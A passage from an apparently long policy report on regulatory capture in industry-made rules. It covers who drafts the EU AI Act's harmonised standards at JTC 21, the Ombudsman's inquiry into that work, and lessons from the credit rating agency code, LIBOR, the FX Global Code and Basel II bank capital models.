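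From the EU's point of view, the international text had two problems. It dealt with organisations and their processes, while the AI Act regulates products. It also treated risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have balanced people's rights against "opportunity and profit", according to the same expert. The Commission ruled the text unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest. In 2024, JTC 21 also turned down joint development with ISO and IEC for its standards on risk management and trustworthiness, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

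Corporate Europe Observatory puts the resulting delay at more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay because they preferred to keep the work at the international level, but the group offers no document showing this.

By Carpenter and Moss's definition, the dispute looks like a failed attempt at capture. The Act sets the public-interest benchmark, and there is testimony that companies pressed for a text that departed from it. But the draft on risk management still follows the Act. It now covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations themselves. Companies may also have had an innocent reason for wanting a single global standard, because a second one costs them money.

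### Who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whose involvement was clear from others' posts, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages. The resulting list had 143 names.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
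| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55 per cent. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

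The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every membership, although several insiders thought the list seemed accurate. It sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but consultants probably were, because they sell their expertise and so have a reason to advertise their membership that civil servants lack.

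A later survey, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025, seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be roughly right, because counting the 24 consultants on the Observatory's list as independents would reduce the corporate share from 55 to 38 per cent. It is important to know who pays these consultants, but they do not have to declare that publicly.

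The few national standards bodies that publish lists of their members provide better evidence, because national delegations cast the votes in JTC 21 and the figures do not depend on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society had 4 per cent in France and 2 of 89 members in Britain. Membership does not measure influence, however. An officer of one national committee said that about twenty people there really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

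### What the interviewees described

Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. Several described how one company could be represented through several countries. A company with offices in five member states can join five national standards bodies and send an expert from each. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments when they worked for the same firm. Another expert had watched people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, and said, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." This matters because the process depends on consensus, and a chair who sees seven countries agree may reasonably think the matter is settled.

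The interviewees described other methods as well:

- Companies hire consultants to join national bodies in countries where they have no office.
- They offer their internal policies as a first draft, which gives them the initial wording when a working group starts from an empty page.
- They supply officials. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position that the national committee has agreed, but can do so with more or less conviction.
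- They write the text at ISO and IEC first, where civil society is scarcer. More than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones.

Smaller groups find it hard to keep up. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, and experts usually pay for their own travel. The EU gives the trade union confederation ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, but these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI.

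Some of these accounts are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check them against the minutes, which are confidential. The makeup of the working groups suggests that companies do not control everything. Small Business Standards chairs the group that hosts the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every group.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It asked for the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes to be made public, and for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September. In her opening letter, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She found this hard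 to reconcile with the *James Elliott* ruling.

The Commission answered in February 2026 and accepted that it had a "central role" before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers, who explain the Act and warn the drafters about problems but have no vote and do not write any of the text. For the final review, the Commission would use its own AI specialists instead of the outside consultants who had checked other standards. This avoids one conflict of interest, because the consultancy EY had done such reviews and also had people in JTC 21.

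The Commission conceded little on openness. It said that it did not hold a list of the experts' employers, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, saying they would exclude AI providers and their knowledge. A year earlier, in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission had acknowledged that industry had a majority and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical".

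The argument is sound for cybersecurity or the format of logs, which few people outside industry understand as well as those inside it. It is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because technical knowledge does not settle that question. Publishing affiliations is also largely a separate matter from the rules on conflicts of interest. A Microsoft engineer could contribute just as much if everybody knew she worked for Microsoft.

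The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. Anjinho found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. An Ombudsman cannot compel an institution to act, so the new Standardisation Regulation may do more for openness if Parliament and Council keep the proposed duty to publish a list of participants.

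### A second drafting track

One proposal is for the Commission to lead a second drafting track alongside JTC 21's. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Even then, it may do so only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is likely within a reasonable time. The missed deadlines of 2025 arguably opened this route for most of the ten areas.

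The Commission has not adopted common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to at that stage and might fill the gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Guidance would help providers, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity. If the Commission waits for the finished standards, it would also start writing its own specifications only after rejecting them, perhaps with a few months left before the duties apply.

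A second track could start earlier, and the prospect of an official alternative would give CEN and CENELEC a reason to hurry. But drafting two complete sets of standards would be wasteful. The Commission needed a dozen officials just to comment on JTC 21's texts, and companies might delay preparing until they knew which set would prevail. Dividing the work by subject would make more sense. JTC 21 could keep the test methods, logging and cybersecurity, and the Commission could set the limits on risks to people's rights in the most sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, after public consultation. Companies would still have to supply much of the evidence on what their systems can achieve, but they would no longer choose the limits.

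## Industry codes for credit ratings, LIBOR and foreign exchange

Financial regulators have often relied on codes with much less legal backing than a European product standard. Securities regulators wrote one for credit rating agencies, a trade association of banks ran the LIBOR interest rate under its own rules, and central banks and currency dealers wrote the FX Global Code together. The rating agency code and LIBOR both failed badly in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The FX Global Code is still in use, but little is known about how well firms follow it.

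A code can fail because its text is out of date, because nobody checks compliance, or because its authors gain from keeping it weak. The cause matters because a better text won't help if nobody checks whether firms follow it.

### A rating agency code written by regulators

A credit rating agency gives an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The large agencies charge the borrower for this, so a strict agency risks losing customers to a generous one. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members are securities regulators from around the world, addressed such conflicts of interest in its *Code of Conduct Fundamentals for Credit Rating Agencies* (2004). IOSCO later noted that few countries had laws on rating agencies at the time.

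IOSCO agreed broad principles in September 2003. It released a draft code in October 2004, took public comments until 16 November, and published the final text on 23 December, about 15 months after the principles. IOSCO (2004) stressed in its press release that it had consulted rating agencies, debt issuers and investors, but the regulators controlled the text.

IOSCO's code for credit rating agencies had no legal effect, so no authority had to approve it. Each agency was to publish its own code of conduct and either follow IOSCO's provisions or explain why it did not. This approach works only if somebody can act on a poor explanation, as shareholders can under company law. But investors who used credit ratings mostly didn't pay for them and had few other agencies to turn to.

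The EU decided to rely on this code. In January 2006 the European Commission announced that existing securities laws covered the most important matters and that the case for new legislation "remains unproven", according to a press release carried by the financial news site Mondo Visione. It said it would consider new proposals if compliance with the code was clearly unsatisfactory. This commitment was weaker than a fallback power, because Parliament and the Council would have had to pass any new law.

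The Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR), which brought together the EU's national regulators, was responsible for checking compliance. It planned to compare the agencies' published codes with IOSCO's, and the Commission also wanted to know how the agencies applied the code from day to day. In *Credit Rating Agencies* (2006), a letter to the commissioner responsible, CESR replied that its main view so far was that implementation should rely on self-regulation. It reported that Moody's, Standard & Poor's, Fitch and Dominion Bond Rating Service had agreed to a voluntary framework under which they would, for instance, explain any substantial incident involving an issuer to the regulator in that issuer's market.

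Early reviews were favourable. In a January 2007 release carried by Mondo Visione, the Commission said CESR's work had confirmed that self-regulation "functions reasonably well". IOSCO noted in its own review that investors, governments, issuers and the agencies had all praised the code. The main problem it found was uneven implementation among smaller agencies.

Meanwhile, the largest agencies were giving their highest ratings to securities backed by risky American mortgages. A bank would pool thousands of loans and divide the pool into layers, with the bottom layers taking the first losses. The agencies' models determined how large the top layer could be, so the bank could discuss a draft with an agency and adjust the layers until the top one just earned the rating the bank wanted. A few banks arranged most of these deals and could take the next one to another agency. When house prices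 fell, the agencies downgraded thousands of the securities, including many with the top rating.

CESR could not have found this by reading codes of conduct, because an agency could publish an excellent policy on conflicts of interest and still let commercial pressure affect its ratings.

In October 2007 EU finance ministers asked the Commission to examine the rating agencies' conflicts of interest, the transparency of their methods and their delays in reassessing ratings. IOSCO revised its code in May 2008, 41 months after the first version. Among other changes, it told agencies to bar their analysts from recommending how to design structured products that the agency would rate. The European Commission (2008) proposed a binding regulation later that year without waiting to see whether the revised code worked, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in September 2009. The regulation required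 agencies to register and submit to supervision, with penalties for breaches. In its recitals, Parliament and the Council criticised the agencies for reflecting worsening market conditions too late and for adjusting their ratings too slowly as the crisis deepened. They still encouraged agencies to follow the IOSCO code voluntarily.

The 2004 code needed more detail on structured products, but IOSCO added much of it within months once it tried. Regulators, who had no ratings to sell, wrote the code. Weak checking therefore explains more of the failure than the code's content or who wrote it, since no European authority was examining how the agencies produced their ratings. Inspections might not have been enough either. The agencies' models used far too optimistic assumptions about house prices, and a supervisor might well have accepted them, as bank supervisors accepted many of the banks'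 own risk models.

### How banks set LIBOR

The London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from each other without collateral. Their trade body, the British Bankers' Association (BBA), published it every working day. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), LIBOR covered ten currencies and fifteen borrowing periods, and contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it.

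For each currency, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they thought they could borrow. The panels ranged from six banks for the Danish krone to eighteen for the US dollar, according to *The LIBOR Scandal* (2013). The calculation dropped roughly the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest, which is called a trimmed mean. With eight banks, it might look like this:

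| | Submissions, lowest to highest (%) | The four that count (%) | LIBOR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All banks honest | 2.90, 2.94, 2.96, 3.00, 3.02, 3.06, 3.10, 3.20 | 2.96, 3.00, 3.02, 3.06 | 3.01 |
| One bank submits 2.90 instead of 3.06 | 2.90, 2.90, 2.94, 2.96, 3.00, 3.02, 3.10, 3.20 | 2.94, 2.96, 3.00, 3.02 | 2.98 |

The calculation discards the dishonest submission, but LIBOR still falls by 0.03 percentage points because a lower rate takes the bank's former place among the middle four. If the bank owes three months' interest at LIBOR on contracts worth £10 billion, it saves £750,000. Trimming did protect LIBOR against isolated extremes, so the rate would not have changed if the bank at 3.20 per cent had submitted 5 per cent. But if every bank had understated its costs by 0.10 points, LIBOR would have fallen by the same amount.

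Banks had two reasons to misstate their submissions. Derivatives traders asked colleagues to submit rates that would make their positions more profitable. During the crisis, banks also wanted to protect their reputations by submitting low rates, since the BBA published each bank's figures and a high figure suggested that other banks did not trust the bank that submitted it. Investigators called this second practice "lowballing".

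LIBOR was self-regulated, although contracts around the world depended on it. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) set rules that had no legal effect, and neither submitting rates nor administering LIBOR was a regulated activity in Britain. A BBA committee of market participants oversaw the process, and critics complained that it was not transparent.

### What regulators heard, and what the BBA did

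British regulators received many warnings. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, later had its auditors search its records from January 2007 to May 2009. They searched 17 million documents and emails and read about 97,000 that mentioned LIBOR or its euro equivalent. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013) lists 74 sets of communications that referred, or could have been read as referring, to lowballing, the first from September 2007. Twenty-six referred to it directly, mostly between April and June 2008. The clearest were telephone calls from Barclays in March and April 2008. The auditors found no reference to manipulation by traders.

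The FSA had some excuse for missing the problem. Banks had almost stopped lending to each other for some periods, so LIBOR would have behaved strangely even if every submission had been honest. The Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund looked at the same oddities in 2008 and did not conclude that banks were lowballing. FSA staff were also busy with banks that might collapse. But the auditors thought the staff should have considered lowballing, particularly from April 2008. LIBOR was not on the list of regulated activities, but the FSA's general principles for the conduct of banks still applied, and it later used them to fine Barclays.

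The BBA conducted its own review of LIBOR in 2008, keeping the basic method and promising closer oversight. The FSA contributed, but the auditors criticised the FSA for concentrating on the BBA's role and neglecting its own, especially after the BBA announced the review. Barclays continued submitting artificially low rates until May 2009.

The association had a clear conflict of interest, because the banks it represented submitted the rates and some profited from distorting them. The FSA's failure looks more like incapacity than capture. A bank told FSA staff fairly directly what was happening, but they did not pass the information to people who might have acted on it.

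### The Wheatley Review

In June 2012 the FSA fined Barclays £59.5 million for misconduct over LIBOR and its euro equivalent. The government then asked Martin Wheatley, a managing director of the FSA, to review the system. His final report came out in September, more than four years after Barclays' telephone calls. Its ten recommendations included the following:

- Administering LIBOR and submitting rates should become regulated activities, and manipulation a crime.
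- A new administrator, chosen by tender, should replace the BBA.
- Banks should support their submissions with data on actual transactions, keep records and undergo regular outside audits.
- The BBA should drop currencies and borrowing periods with too few transactions.
- It should publish each bank's submissions only after three months, so that they revealed less about the bank's current health.

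The UK government accepted every recommendation. The British Bankers' Association (2012) said it would support handing LIBOR to somebody else.

Wheatley's plan moved LIBOR from self-regulation to co-regulation. Market participants would keep a significant role, rather than officials taking over completely. The new administrator would write a code of conduct for the banks, and a regulator would be able to punish banks that broke it.

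These changes dealt with the authors' conflicts of interest and with weak checking. It was harder to fix the text's requirement that banks estimate the cost of a kind of loan they were making less and less often. Wheatley thought reform could save LIBOR and that replacing it would risk serious financial instability. Regulators eventually replaced it, mostly with rates based on actual transactions, and the last LIBOR rates ended in September 2024.

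### The FX Global Code

Currency traders had their own benchmark scandal soon afterwards. Many investment funds trade at a benchmark exchange rate calculated from deals around 4 p.m. in London. Traders at several large banks used chat rooms to share information about clients' orders, and traded in ways that moved this rate. Regulators fined the banks billions of dollars. In 2015, central banks began work with the industry on a single worldwide code, the FX Global Code, which they launched in May 2017.

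The Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC), which maintains the Code, brings together central banks and private firms. GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2026) list a chairman from the Bank of Mexico and vice-chairmen from a Canadian bank and an Australian investment manager. Representatives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley also attended. Public officials and firms with a direct interest in the Code therefore both help to write it.

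The Code is voluntary. A firm that adopts it signs a "statement of commitment", which it can post on a public register, and then judges its own compliance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recognised the Code in 2019 as a description of proper market conduct, which makes it useful evidence there. But as IOSCO observed in a 2024 consultation, the bodies that write such codes cannot monitor or enforce them. A regulator can act against a dealer that breaks the Code only if the dealer has also broken ordinary law.

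Every three years, the Global Foreign Exchange Committee (GFXC) considers whether the FX Global Code needs a review. The GFXC's *Outcomes of the Three-Year Review of the FX Global Code* (2025) describes the latest changes, and FX Markets' *Updates to FX Global Code include pre-hedging guidance* covers the 2021 changes.

| Main revisions | Months since the previous one | Principles changed, out of 55 |
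|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 7 (since launch) | 1 |
| July 2021 | 43 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 41 | 5 |

The 2024 changes covered sharing clients' data, trades that service providers start on a client's behalf, and the risk that one party to a currency trade pays and the other does not. The committee gave affected firms up to a year to adjust. By these measures, the Code is reasonably current, and the committee can update it quickly when it chooses to.

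### Last look

The 2017 revision was about "last look". A currency dealer streams prices to many clients. When a client asks to trade at a quoted price, last look gives the dealer a final chance to refuse, in case the price is out of date or the client lacks credit. If a client asks to buy €10 million at $1.1000 and the market rises to $1.1002 while the dealer is deciding, the dealer can refuse, and the client has to pay $2,000 more elsewhere. If the market falls to $1.0998 instead, the dealer can accept and make $2,000 by buying the euros at the lower price. This option is worth more the longer the dealer waits.

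A dealer could also trade on its knowledge of the client's request before deciding whether to accept it. The original Code called this "likely inconsistent with good market practice". The committee asked for views on the day it launched the Code, and GFXC (2017) reported 33 responses. About a third saw possible benefits for clients, such as fewer refusals. Two thirds objected, and most of those who asked for tougher wording were banks. In December the committee removed the qualifier and told firms not to trade on this information. It made an exception for dealers who take no risk and pass the whole trade on to the client under a disclosed arrangement.

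Some dealers also added a delay to see where the market went. GFXC's *Execution Principles Working Group Report on Last Look* (2021) said that any delay longer than the checks require is contrary to the Code, although this guidance is not formally part of the Code. *GFXC confirms zero hold times in last look*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that some in the market called the clarification a "game changer".

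Dealers seem to have changed their behaviour. Barzykin (2026), in *Dynamic slippage control and rejection feedback in spot FX market making*, writes that current institutional practice is to decide whether to accept a request as soon as it arrives. This is only modest evidence, because he works for HSBC, a large dealer, and gives no figures. The Code may not be the only cause of the change, because clients can also move to trading venues where quotes are firm. One such venue, LMAX Exchange, complained in 2017 that the Code did too little to restrict last look, though it had a commercial reason to say so because it competes with dealers who use the practice.

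Dealers still choose how far the price may move before they refuse a trade. Barzykin's model suggests that, in return, a dealer who can refuse outdated requests offers clients a narrower gap between its buying and selling prices as the delay between quote and request grows.

### Pre-hedging

The Code has changed less on pre-hedging, in which a dealer trades ahead of an expected order from a client. A dealer who expects to sell a client €500 million may buy some euros beforehand to avoid buying them all in a rush later. This can get the client a better price, but it can also push the price up before the client trades. That risk is greater when a client asks five dealers for quotes and all five start buying, although only one will win the order.

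Principle 11 of the Code allows pre-hedging if the dealer trades on its own account, intends to benefit the client, and does not disadvantage the client or disrupt the market. A rule like this does not go out of date, but a client who sees only the final price can hardly judge what the dealer intended.

In 2016 the Australian bank Westpac traded ahead of an A$12 billion interest-rate swap, although it knew the client was worried about this. Each hundredth of a percentage point on the price cost the client about A$4.7 million. In January 2024 a court declared the bank's conduct unconscionable and imposed the maximum penalty of A$1.8 million, plus A$8 million for the regulator's costs. The Code does not cover interest-rate swaps, but the case suggests that the law backing such codes deters little when the maximum penalty is so small.

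Some market participants have asked the committee for stricter limits on pre-hedging. It refused, saying that the Code sets out principles and is not meant to be prescriptive (Risk.net, *GFXC sees no changes to code on pre-hedging*). IOSCO then took up the question for all financial markets. Its draft recommendations largely copied the industry codes, according to Risk.net's *Iosco mimics industry codes to tackle pre-hedging dilemma*. The law firm Linklaters calls the final version less prescriptive and expects dealers to welcome it (*IOSCO finalises guidance on pre-hedging*).

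IOSCO (2025) published its final report on pre-hedging on 3 November 2025 as guidance for regulators. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Summary of IOSCO's Pre-Hedging Final Report*, it recommends that dealers disclose the practice, seek clients' consent when the relationship begins and let them withdraw it. Hemstedt (2025), in *IOSCO Publishes Report on Pre-Hedging*, found that the recommendations otherwise added little clarity.

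Principle 11 may be so loose because dealers help to write the Code and profit from wide discretion. But central banks helped to write it too, and the firms IOSCO consulted disagreed about competitive quotes. Some argued that a dealer without its own stock might be unable to quote if it could not pre-hedge, which would leave clients with fewer quotes.

### Who follows the Code

The number of statements of commitment overstates the Code's reach. The committee counted 1,388 in December 2025, 64 per cent of them from banks, according to GFXC's *Minutes Global Foreign Exchange Committee Meeting* (2025). Six months later it counted 1,549, but 120 of the additions came from including Indonesia's register in the total, and only 18 entries in 2026 were new. The committee has also warned that a firm on several registers may be counted more than once.

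Dealers' customers are less likely than dealers to adopt the Code. In a 2023 survey of 333 firms, GFXC (2024) found that 80 per cent of firms on the selling side had fully adopted it, compared with 51 per cent on the buying side. Firms that answer such a survey probably care more about the Code than most. The research firm Coalition Greenwich found that 90 per cent of companies that use the currency market had not adopted the Code in 2023, and 66 per cent did not know it existed.

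Customers could in theory enforce the Code by refusing to deal with firms that have not signed it, though this would only put pressure on dealers to sign, not to follow it. In the committee's survey, 59 per cent of firms required or expected a statement from those they traded with, but only 41 of the 333 firms, or 12 per cent, said they would trade less or stop trading if they did not get one.

The survey also covered conduct. Among firms to which the questions applied, 94 per cent said that their counterparties always or often handled orders fairly and openly, but only 76 per cent said that they were always or often open about pre-hedging. These figures are only firms' impressions of one another. More than half of the respondents were on the selling side, and customers cannot see most of what a dealer does. The committee has designed standard disclosure sheets on which dealers can state,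 for example, the length of their last look. In June 2026 its working group reported that few dealers and platforms used them, partly because they were voluntary.

Revisions have kept the Code fairly current and tightened its guidance on last look against some dealers' wishes. Its main weakness is that no outsider checks whether the firms that signed it comply.

The next review is due in 2027. A working group is studying how AI and digital assets may change the market, and Lambert (2026) reports in *FX Code Review will Include Digital Asset Tech, Assess Pre-Hedging Guidance* that the committee may also reconsider pre-hedging. To prepare, GFXC (2026) launched a new survey in August, again asking market participants about adoption and their views on the Code, so the committee will learn little about whether dealers keep their commitments.

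## Bank capital rules based on banks' own risk models

Dealers who sign the FX Global Code judge their own compliance, but little depends on their answer. Large banks have much more at stake when they assess their own risk. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, they can use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, and a lower risk estimate saves them money.

Capital is mostly shareholders' money. It absorbs losses, so a bank with enough of it can write off bad loans and still repay its depositors. Banks tend to want less of it than regulators do because borrowed money is cheaper, partly for tax reasons and partly because lenders expect governments to rescue large banks.

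Basel II was written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which then brought together central banks and supervisors from thirteen rich countries. The Committee's agreements have no legal force until members put them into national law. It announced the review that led to Basel II in September 1998 and published the final text 69 months later, in June 2004. Members had until the end of 2006 to apply the agreement, or the end of 2007 for the most advanced models. By then the financial crisis had begun, so the crisis was not a full test of Basel II.

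The co-regulatory part of Basel II is the bank's own risk model. Each bank builds one, a national supervisor approves it, and the law then relies on the results. Supervisors controlled the text of Basel II, so it isn't an industry code in the ordinary sense.

### How a model sets a bank's capital

The first Basel agreement, from 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of each loan multiplied by a risk weight. The weight was zero for government bonds from rich countries and 100 per cent for company loans, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for every €100 million it lent to companies. *From failure to failure* (Lall, 2011) explains how banks exploited these weights. A loan to a blue-chip company required as much capital as a customer's overdraft, so banks had a reason to move towards the riskier, better-paying loans within each category.

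Basel II kept the 8 per cent capital requirement but made the risk weights more sensitive to risk. Smaller banks would use standard weights, some of them linked to rating agencies' credit ratings. Large banks could estimate each borrower's probability of default themselves, and a formula would turn the estimate into a risk weight. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million to companies, estimates that each has a 1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, expects to lose 45 per cent of any loan that defaults, and will be repaid in two and a half years on average.

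1. The formula estimates how many loans would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The answer is 14.0 per cent.
2. It subtracts the 1 per cent that default in an average year, because the bank should cover those losses from its income. That leaves 13.0 per cent.
3. It multiplies this by the 45 per cent loss, which gives 5.9 per cent.
4. It adds about a quarter because the loans run for longer than a year. The bank needs capital of 7.4 per cent, or €7.4 million, which corresponds to a risk weight of 92 per cent.

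In symbols, the first step is Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)). Here p is the probability of default, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and R, which lies between 0.12 and 0.24 for large companies, expresses how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble together. The same calculation with other estimates gives these results:

| Estimated probability of default | Defaults in the very bad year | Risk weight | Capital for €100 million |
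|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.8% | 70% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | 14.0% | 92% | €7.4 million |
| 1.5% | 16.9% | 106% | €8.4 million |
| 2% | 19.0% | 115% | €9.2 million |

A bank that lowers its estimate from 1 to 0.5 per cent therefore needs a quarter less capital for the same loans. The table leaves out a 6 per cent mark-up that the Committee added to stop total capital from falling.

One of the Committee's stated aims was to at least maintain the overall level of capital, but its own trials suggested that the new rules would not do so. According to Lall, an American trial found that minimum requirements would fall by an average of 15.5 per cent at banks using the advanced models. In an international trial in 2006, the fall was as much as 26.7 per cent, while requirements rose by 1.7 per cent at banks using the standard weights.

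### Models that found too little risk

Lower requirements would have been justified if the loans had been safer than the old rules assumed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether they were, using data on individual loans in Germany. German banks introduced their models in stages, so for a time some loans were under the new system and others under standard weights, and the researchers could compare the two groups under the same economic conditions.

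The banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. In the example above, a bank that estimated 1 per cent when the true figure was 1.5 to 2 per cent would have held an eighth to a fifth too little capital. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often and lost more money than loans made under the standard weights.

Behn and colleagues also found that banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risks that the reported estimates left out. In the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) found that the underreporting was greater at banks that had more to gain from it. Honest mistakes could explain part of the underreporting, because the banks had built their models in good years and a recession followed, but a recession alone would not produce this difference between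 banks.

The models also helped large banks compete with small ones. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, Behn and colleagues estimated that banks that used models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to other banks.

The Basel Committee looked for inconsistency directly by comparing how different banks measured the same risks. For its *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2013) report on trading, 15 international banks calculated the risk of the same hypothetical portfolio and got markedly different results. Its *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) covered ordinary lending, using supervisory data from more than 100 banks. Of these, 32 also supplied their risk estimates for governments, banks and companies to which several of them had lent.

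The 32 banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, these differences could raise or lower the reported ratio by as much as 2 percentage points, though most banks were closer to the benchmark. Most of the variation across the larger sample came from real differences in what the banks owned. The exercise could not show which banks were right, since a bank with a high estimate might have been too cautious. The German study is stronger evidence of bias because it compared estimates with actual defaults.

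### Did large banks capture the Committee?

Lall argues that large banks got the rules they wanted because they reached the Committee first. He draws on Committee documents, press releases, industry submissions and interviews. The main lobby group was the Institute of International Finance (IIF), which represents large international banks. A former Committee chairman had co-founded the IIF, and its managing director was a close friend of William McDonough, who chaired the Committee for most of the negotiations.

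By November 1997, the IIF was asking for recognition of banks' internal models. Supervisors were sceptical, and in 1998 Bank of England economists warned that the models were hard for outsiders to assess. The Committee's first paper, in 1999, gave the idea only a few paragraphs. By mid-2000, after more lobbying, every member had accepted it, and the second draft, in 2001, set it out in detail. Small banks and developing countries then objected, but an official of an American association of community banks told Lall that the approach was "already set in stone".

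Lall gives a similar account of securitisations, the pools of loans that rating agencies graded generously before the crisis. The Committee first proposed a 20 per cent risk weight for the top-rated layers. After the industry complained, it cut the weight to 7 per cent for banks with advanced models, which reduced the capital required for a €100 million holding from €1.6 million to €560,000. Banks on the standard approach still had to use 20 per cent.

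Lall's choice of cases weakens this evidence. He tabulates nine industry demands on Basel II and its successor, Basel III, and the industry got at least part of what it wanted on all nine. He does not count the demands that failed. He also judged Basel III, which the Committee agreed in 2010, too soon. The Committee initially made Basel III's leverage ratio, a simple limit on borrowing, non-binding. Lall treats this as a victory for the banks, but the Committee later made the ratio binding.

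*Transnational regulatory capture* (Young, 2012) draws on archives and interviews with participants. Young agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access but finds that it did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. The article grew out of a thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (Young, 2010), which compared lobbying campaigns in five countries and at international level. The campaigns' success depended heavily on whether businesses were in conflict with each other, and no single condition guaranteed success.

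A count by the political scientist Goldbach supports Young. International banks got 17 of their proposals into Basel II and failed with 26, while the Committee succeeded with 28 and failed with 17. But the count weights every proposal equally, and the decision to accept internal models was probably worth more to large banks than many of the proposals they lost.

Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) provide the most systematic evidence in *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation*. They reconstructed the positions of American, British, French, German and Japanese supervisors on 30 issues in Basel II and III, mainly from leaks to the trade publication Risk.net, and compared them with the position of each country's largest bank. Supervisors objected to a proposal 36 times, and each time their country's largest bank objected too. On 83 other occasions, the largest bank objected but its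 supervisor backed the proposal or did not oppose it.

The supervisors seem to have been most concerned about foreign competition. They objected in 28 of the 36 cases where their own largest bank opposed a proposal more than its foreign counterparts did, but in only 8 of the 83 where the banks were equally opposed. This looks more like protecting national champions than obeying banks in general. Yet Haselmann and colleagues found that supervisors who had worked for large banks sided with them more, and that small banks had no separate influence even where they were collectively more important. The figures are somewhat uncertain, because the researchers counted a supervisor as not opposed whenever they found no report of an objection.

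A better test of Lall against Young would list every demand the industry made, weight each by its effect on capital, and compare the first proposal with the final rule. Commain (2022) compared the first and final texts on 29 Basel III issues. Such a comparison cannot settle the dispute by itself, because Lall thinks the most important lobbying happened before there was a detailed proposal. Historians would also need the Committee's internal papers from 1998 to 2000 to see what supervisors planned before the IIF persuaded them, and whether they changed their minds because of its evidence or its access.

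Basel II is a stronger case of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test than the European standards are. The Committee's aim of maintaining capital provides a benchmark, its trials showed a departure from that aim, and the IIF openly campaigned for the models. It is uncertain how much of the departure the campaign caused, because supervisors also had good reasons to replace the crude 1988 weights.

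### The output floor

In December 2017 the Committee completed Basel III with a package that limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The central measure is the output floor. A bank multiplies each asset by its risk weight and adds up the results, once using its own models and once using the standard weights. If the modelled total is below 72.5 per cent of the standard total, the bank must use 72.5 per cent of the standard total instead.

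If the standard total is €100 billion and the modelled total is €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 per cent, its minimum capital rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion. The floor's main attraction is that the supervisor doesn't need to find the error in the model.

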